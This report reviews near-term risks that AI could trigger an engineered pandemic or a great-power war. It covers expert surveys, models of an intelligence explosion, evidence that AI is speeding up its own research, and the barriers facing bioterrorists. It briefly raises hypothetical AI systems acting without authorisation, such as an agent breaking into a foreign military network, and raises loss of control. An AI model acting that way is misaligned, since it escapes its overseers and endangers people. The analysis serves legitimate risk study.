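# Near-term societal shocks from advanced AI: engineered pandemics and great-power escalation

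## What counts as a societal shock from AI

A societal shock is a sudden harm too large for the responsible institutions to absorb in the time they have. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable within a few years, and researchers disagree about how much danger this brings and how soon, including the danger of societal shocks. Two possible shocks could kill very large numbers of people in the near term, meaning from now to about 2030. One is an epidemic that someone starts deliberately with AI's help. The other is a war between major powers that AI provokes or accelerates.

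Most of the worry is about language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, including computer code and answers to scientific questions. An AI agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that can also search the web, run software and work through a task of many steps with little human supervision. This means it can do part of a task as well as explain it, as long as that part happens on a computer.

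### Size, speed and capacity

Whether a harm is a shock depends on its size, how fast it arrives and how much of it institutions can absorb. To illustrate the effect of speed, suppose a country's hospitals can treat 5,000 patients a week for some disease, and 100,000 people will need treatment. If the cases spread evenly over 100 weeks, 1,000 patients arrive each week and the hospitals cope. If the same 100,000 arrive within five weeks, the hospitals treat 25,000 in that time and 75,000 are still waiting.

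Capacity is the quantity a society can build in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped produce, calls it resilience, which it defines as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples for a biological attack include early detection networks and stockpiles of medicines. The report found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures would work against AI-related harms, so capacity is also the hardest of the three quantities to measure.

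National security analysts use a similar breakdown, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Converging Risks*, illustrates it with polio. The virus survived, but vaccination made people so much less vulnerable that the overall risk fell sharply. The think tank adds that the formula is a rule of thumb, because the factors affect each other, as when attackers adapt to defences. Speed and capacity also affect each other. In a fast epidemic nurses fall ill too, so hospitals lose capacity just when they need it.

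COVID-19 easily passes the test. It killed millions of people, and hospitals in several countries ran short of beds, staff and protective equipment within weeks of the first large outbreaks in early 2020. Vaccines arrived quickly by historical standards but still took about a year.

The 2008 financial crisis qualifies as a societal shock, though it is a slightly harder case. The bad mortgage lending behind it had built up over years, but the test is how fast the harm arrives, and credit markets seized up within days of the investment bank Lehman Brothers failing in September 2008. The crisis also exceeded the capacity that existed when it struck. The banking system survived, but governments had to create rescue programmes and emergency lending on a scale that their ordinary arrangements did not provide for.

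Slow job loss does not count as a shock, even if the total harm is large. If AI removed a tenth of a country's jobs over twenty years, many workers would retire or retrain in that time, and a legislature could rewrite unemployment insurance more than once. The same loss within eighteen months would probably be a shock. Evidence so far points towards the slower version. As of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, though they found some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Adoption also takes time. They note that medical AI which matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Slow job loss may still deserve more political attention than some shocks do.

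Small accidents fall outside the definition for another reason. Their combined harm can be large, but it builds up gradually. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) discusses AI incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars. All of them fall well below a national catastrophe, but he argues that enough of them could cancel out much of AI's benefit.

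### Three ways AI can be involved

The most familiar route to a shock is that AI helps someone who already wants to cause harm do what they could not do before. In biology, the size of that help is uncertain because laboratory work takes manual skill as well as knowledge. People have to grow living material, keep it free of contamination, measure it and work out why an experiment failed, and they learn much of this by practising beside someone experienced. A language model can explain these tasks but cannot physically do them. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, such as the internet.

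AI can also cause a shock by changing what leaders expect of their rivals, even if nobody misuses an AI system and no system malfunctions. The clearest example involves nuclear deterrence, in which a state prevents an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If a government believes, even wrongly, that a rival's AI will soon be able to find and destroy its nuclear weapons or give the rival an unbeatable military lead, it may consider acting before that happens.

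In the remaining route, an AI system takes a step that nobody authorised, perhaps because its developers specified its goal badly or because it found an unexpected way to complete a task. How seriously people take this depends on what they think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a view of AI as "normal technology", in which humans remain the only actors, with an "autonomous power" view, in which AI systems increasingly become actors too.

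In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that reviews the field, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead divide the risks into misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through society. Misuse matches the supply of a capability fairly well, as misalignment does action outside instructions. Leaders' expectations fit less neatly, because Grey and Segerie treat racing between competitors mainly as something that makes other risks worse, whereas a fearful government could start a war even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. The routes can also combine. For example, an AI agent could break into a foreign military network without orders, and that country's government could read the intrusion as the start of an attack.

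### Scenarios, forecasts and risk estimates

People who write about AI catastrophes often switch between three kinds of claim without saying which one they are making. A scenario describes a sequence of events that could happen. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. A risk estimate combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills ten million people gives an expected loss of 100,000 lives a year.

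Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems still need substantial human help and review. In the second, progress slows, and they become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and by 2030 they can complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and they match or surpass humans at cognitive work. The OECD judged all four plausible, meaning that the evidence does not rule them out. A scenario that is plausible in this sense could have a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

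A plausible scenario can be improbable because every step in it has to happen. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 60% chance once the earlier ones have occurred. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence has a probability of only about 8%. Adding detail usually makes a scenario more convincing, but it cannot make the scenario more likely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same discipline to extinction scenarios, writing that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others.

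This reasoning can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Several different sequences can lead to the same outcome, and where they exclude one another, their probabilities add up. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one detailed story about an AI-assisted epidemic estimates only the chance of that story, which may be much lower than the chance of such an epidemic by any path.

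### The wider list of candidates

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories and eight headings:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- **Malfunctions:** reliability challenges and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

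The authors state that a risk's presence on the list does not imply that it is likely or severe. Its absence should not be taken as evidence about likelihood or severity either. Great-power war has no heading of its own, but the authors had limited their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a war that begins with one government's fear of another does not fit neatly within it.

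Cyberattacks are the fastest of the other candidates. The Federation of American Scientists describes NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself between connected computer networks and disrupted organisations far beyond its original target. AI may help attackers find more weaknesses to exploit, but it may also help defenders repair them first, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. A large attack on power or water supplies could be a societal shock, although most of the deaths it caused would be indirect and engineers can often restore machines from backups.

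Labour disruption could be enormous, but it becomes a shock only if employers adopt AI much faster than they have adopted most technologies. Concentration of power, in which AI gives a few companies, officials or states control over everyone else, could also do lasting damage without institutions failing suddenly, although a coup would be an exception. Grey and Segerie class it among the risks that accumulate.

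Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In principle this could be worse than any pandemic or war, since some researchers think it could end in human extinction. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant abilities. Its severity is hard to estimate because there is no past case to compare it with.

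Pandemics and great-power wars have happened before. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. Their historical comparisons are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They give nuclear war and engineered pandemics as possible future examples. Unlike most of the other candidates, both keep causing more harm after the first event even if AI plays no further part, because infected people infect others and states under attack strike back. That is a reason to examine them first on grounds of severity, but it doesn't show how likely either one is.

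### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) systematically compares AI risks using a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

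The experts considered 24 risks, which earlier researchers had distilled from 74 existing frameworks. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for a business-as-usual world with no additional AI-specific measures and once for a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

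The five risks with the highest average severity were almost tied:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
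| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also let all the experts, whatever their speciality, name the three risks that concerned them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%).

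There are good reasons to discount these startling numbers. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them, because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The threshold for catastrophe is also uneven. It treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, which values each death at $100,000, far below the millions of dollars at which American regulators value a life saved. An expert could therefore have given "catastrophe" a 20% chance while thinking mostly about economic losses.

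People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They cite forecasting tournaments that produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for an event with a threshold of around 800 million deaths rather than one million. The gap between the two sets of numbers therefore reflects both a real disagreement and a difference in definitions.

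A more basic limit of the study is that it contains no separate figure for epidemics or great-power war. Its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category groups biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies and states that race to release unsafe systems, which is different from a government deciding to attack a rival. The study is good evidence that many specialists regard misuse and racing as serious, but estimates of the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic or an AI-driven war have to come from other sources.

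### The premises the argument needs

The case for expecting either shock in the near term rests on four premises.

1. **AI capabilities grow fast.** Systems gain dangerous or militarily important abilities within a few years, perhaps sooner if AI begins to speed up AI research itself. In the OECD's stalled scenario this premise fails.
2. **The growth lowers a barrier or alters an incentive.** For an epidemic, AI has to make some necessary step easier for people who could not otherwise manage it. For a war, it has to make attacking, or escalating a crisis, look better to a government than waiting.
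3. **Some actor responds.** A lower barrier matters only if somebody wants to cross it. Plenty of people already have the skills to do great harm and never try, and governments have often feared a rival's rise without going to war over it.
4. **Defence arrives too late.** Vaccines, safeguards, negotiations or better-protected weapons do not come in time to prevent the harm or keep it within what institutions can absorb.

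When an AI acts outside its instructions, the third premise changes, because the system's own behaviour can replace a human decision to attack. The fourth premise connects the argument to the definition of a shock, because the same capability does much less damage where detection, treatment or diplomacy is already in place. If any premise fails, that route to a shock is blocked, but others may remain open. For example, perfect safeguards on every language model would not reassure a government that fears what its rival's AI will be able to do in two years.

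## How fast AI could advance, and how much time that leaves to adapt

The danger of either shock depends on how quickly AI capabilities grow compared with the defences against them. At the pace of the last few years, governments and companies have some time to prepare. They would have much less in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain how one could happen and weigh the evidence for it. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate their own research and development (R&D).

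### How AI could speed up AI research

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods behind an AI system. Better hardware also drives progress, but new chips need factories that take years to build. A company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost at once, which creates a loop:

1. AI systems learn to do more of the tasks in AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas.
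2. The company runs many copies of these systems, so its effective research workforce grows.
3. The larger workforce finds software improvements sooner, and the company uses them to build better AI systems that cost less to run.
4. The new systems can do more of the research, and the same computers can run more of them, so the workforce grows again.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but AI could do the work of millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation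 assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems, which nobody yet knows.

Feedback of this sort is not new. For example, engineers use computers to design better computer chips. But humans have always done much of the work in each round, and they don't get faster when the chips do. If AI takes over more of the research, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the process.

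### Why progress could fade or accelerate

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The loop accelerates only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of new discoveries.

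Chan and colleagues express the balance as r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose AI already does all the research, so that doubling software quality also doubles the effective workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows.

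Let A be software quality and E the effective amount of research labour. The model is dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being above 1.

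Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 using historical data on three subfields of AI. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The table compares this case with r = 1 and with an invented case where r = 0.8 (λ = 0.8 and β = 1).

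| Returns to research effort | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 13.6 months | 75 months |
| r = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| r = 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |

If r is 1.4, progress is more than ten times as fast by the end of the ninth doubling, about a year and a half after the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

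The tenfold figure shows what follows if r is about 1.4 and is not a forecast. It counts time from the point when AI has fully automated AI research, which has not happened, and assumes that r then stays at that value and that no shortage of computing power or data gets in the way. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make r too low.

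### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of r. Four other frictions are not, and the evidence on them is thinner.

**Compute**, the computing power that AI systems run on, matters because researchers need it to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went into final training runs, with experiments taking the rest. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same machines. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they must. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but methods that work on small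 models sometimes fail on large ones.

**Data** could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly escaped this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method works fairly well for AI research, because a computer can often check whether a change improved a model, but less well for biology, where the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.

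**Hard-to-automate tasks** limit how much AI can speed up a project. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and humans do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project finishes only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

**Long training runs** look like a serious problem for the tenfold calculation. A run can now take three months or more, but if r is 1.4, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much faster. Both are possible to some extent, but Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either can go.

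### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI development is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires at least this kind of acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI systems.

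In their model, acceleration sustains itself when the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which plays the role of r. It is about 1 on their figures, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of the ECI to algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5. The third, the extra research effort that one more ECI point brings, must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

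The measured value seems to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues say AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. Anthropic's models then gained 16 points, and the company's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

This is good evidence that an explosion had not begun by early 2026, but the margin is narrow. If the return to research is 1.4, as in the tenfold calculation, the threshold falls to about 11%, though the two papers measure the return slightly differently. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising.

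### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. They extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months.

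This extrapolation is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, METR has run out of sufficiently long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, so the chart can no longer show clearly whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Second, the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

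Broader indices do show an acceleration, but a new technique can cause one without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

Anthropic's data are more direct evidence about the loop. Chan and colleagues report that AI carried out 1% of the company's R&D work under only loose human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. That is a very fast change, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work AI does is not a measure of how much faster research goes. If the quarter of tasks AI takes over were not causing delays, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

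In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR staff then worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published their findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the main ones. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not rule out 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. AI still helped mostly by assisting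 human researchers. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analytical choices, and 1.4 times when the data include every developer's models. The tests cover work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also cannot examine the evidence properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),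 writing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

Together, the measurements make it likely that AI has accelerated work at one leading company, probably by less than a factor of three and on tasks that suit AI well. None of them shows that the acceleration would continue if computing power stopped growing, but it may already matter for safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

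### Why forecasts differ by decades

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. The group has since changed its dates several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August 2026 the group predicted the same milestone in three ways, using time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, and the group judged that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

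Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view considerably after METR's November findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they say a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, an assumption that is less safe now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown and other leading companies have supported him (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

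These forecasts should not count as evidence separate from METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues name as their biggest single reason for updating. They calculate that the report implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%. AI progress may have surprised them, but a gap this large could also mean that the largely redacted estimate or the model is wrong, which is a reason for caution about a forecast that combines them.

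Others who take short timelines seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even within the AI safety community, most people still expect the extreme risks to be years away.

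The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This explains some of the gap, because an AI that replaces only AI researchers could arrive much earlier. It doesn't explain all of it, because Lifland and colleagues think AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to the institute's definition, may also arrive before 2028.

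The institute conducted its survey before METR's report, and has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. A question about acceleration itself may be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey that asked whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Those estimates are probably too low now, but they were never negligible, and a government that prepares only for the median forecast would be unprepared for an outcome the median expert gave a one-in-five chance.

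### The adaptation buffer

At first, only one or two companies have a dangerous new capability, and they can restrict who uses it. This can give defenders time to prepare. The adaptation buffer is the time from when a capability first exists anywhere to when it is widely available. It often ends with the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can refuse requests and shut down accounts if its model is closed, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already copied.

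The buffer is currently short. Open models lag the best closed models by four months, according to a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, cited by Chan and colleagues. A lag between public releases understates the buffer somewhat, because companies use new models internally first. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 and still had not released it when METR published its report in November. Theft could shorten the buffer. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model too. The four-month estimate also describes general ability, so an open model might catch up faster or slower in a particular field, such as biology.

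A safeguard such as a new monitoring system that several agencies have to agree on and pay for might take 12 months to build. With a four-month buffer, work has to start eight months before the capability exists. This is true at today's pace, without an intelligence explosion.

Faster AI progress makes the problem worse. If the pace doubles, those 12 months bring as much progress as two years at today's pace, and if it rises tenfold, they bring as much as ten. A safeguard designed for the AI that existed when work began could therefore be ten years' progress behind when it starts operating. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent, which gives some idea of how much can change in less than ten years.

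The effect of a tenfold pace on the buffer depends on whether the developers of open models speed up too. If they stayed four months' worth of progress behind, measured at today's pace, the buffer would shrink to about 12 days. If they continued at today's pace, they would need about ten years to match what the leader achieved in one, and the buffer for the leader's newest capabilities would grow to years. A long buffer protects well against small groups that depend on freely available models. But it also means that one company or state is far ahead of everyone else, which could give its rivals a reason to strike first.

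### Preparing early, and the speed of the physical world

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their reason is that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate.

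To show what this would mean for institutions, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Institutions would struggle to keep up because people would think no faster and many official procedures have fixed timetables. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. At ten times the pace, a one-month delay would see as much progress as ten months did before.

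MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI will solve some of the problems it creates. However, some dangers will arrive before AI is both capable and trustworthy enough to help, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. They also think it is worth preparing despite the uncertainty, since the measures take time and nobody will announce the start of an explosion in advance. This part of their case holds up even if a century of progress in a decade is far too fast a forecast, because there is already a gap between a 12-month safeguard and a four-month buffer.

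Critics reply that fast progress in software may not change the world nearly as fast. Drug trials have to wait for patients to respond, particle physicists have to build their machines, and factories need specialised materials from suppliers who may take years to expand. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the results.

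Adoption is also slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition can also hold back AI itself. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

These limits make a rapid transformation of the whole economy unlikely by 2030, but they offer less protection against engineered pandemics and great-power escalation. Physical delays also slow attackers who need laboratories and skilled people, but when attackers need only software, the delays fall mainly on defenders, who still have to persuade legislatures, hire staff and install equipment. In an epidemic, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. A government could also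 become alarmed about a rival's AI years before the rival's factories or armed forces used it.

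## What prevents deliberate epidemics today, and which barriers AI could lower

Someone must do slow physical work to produce and release a virus before it can spread by itself. No terrorist has ever started an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives the usual explanation: such an attack is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, hardly anyone attempts it. AI could make an attack easier and lead more people to attempt one, though how much depends on the attacker and what stops them now.

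### Why contagion matters

Biological weapons use either pathogens, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins, which are poisons that organisms produce. A toxin harms only the people who take it in. Anthrax is an infection, but it very rarely passes from one person to another, so the damage from anthrax, like that from a toxin, depends on how much the attacker makes and how many people it reaches.

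A contagious disease multiplies without further help. If every patient infects two others and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Righetti counts an outbreak of a transmissible disease as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu qualify, but the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States do not.

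Contagion also makes a disease a poor weapon for most purposes, because whoever releases it can't aim it or stop it. The best-known terrorist attempts involved toxins or anthrax. These attempts are good evidence of how hard it is to work with dangerous organisms, but only indirect evidence about epidemics.

### Individuals, groups and states

Righetti uses "lone wolf" for up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or state. The table combines his ranges for skills and money with what Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect AI to add.

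| Actor | Skills and money | Typical motives | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to five people | From no relevant training to a doctorate; $10,000 to $1 million | Personal grievance or ideology | Information and troubleshooting, though a lack of practical skill would still limit them |
| Organised group | Up to dozens of specialists; $1 million to $100 million | Ideology or religion | Information that members can put to use by pooling their skills and equipment |
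| State | Past programmes cost from $30 million (South Africa) to $35 billion (Soviet Union) | Retaliation, sabotage or assassination | Mainly speed, breadth and troubleshooting for specialists it already has |

AI would help individuals most, relative to what they could do without it, because they start with the least. A state would gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more if the state already has specialists, equipment and secret data. AI would add least for an insider who works legitimately with dangerous organisms. Safeguards on AI models would also do little to stop such a person, who may never need to use one.

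States have pursued biological weapons less than their resources would allow. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (Cross and Carus, 2025) reports that only about two dozen countries have run organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Some governments wanted to be able to retaliate, and others wanted a quiet way to kill political opponents. In several countries, influential scientists pushed for a programme even though they had only a vague idea of its military use. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War.

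In April 2025, the US government assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes and that Iran still intended to do research towards one. It was also concerned about some Chinese activities. Cross and Carus, who cite this assessment, doubt that AI will lead more governments to start programmes, since decades of rapid progress in biology have not increased the number of state programmes. This is reasonable evidence, but, as they acknowledge, intelligence agencies have a poor record on such programmes and would probably miss a small secret one.

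### Three barriers, and the AI that might lower them

Righetti identifies three technical barriers facing a lone attacker who wants to cause an epidemic. The attacker must know what to attempt, have the practical skill to do it, and plan the attack without being stopped.

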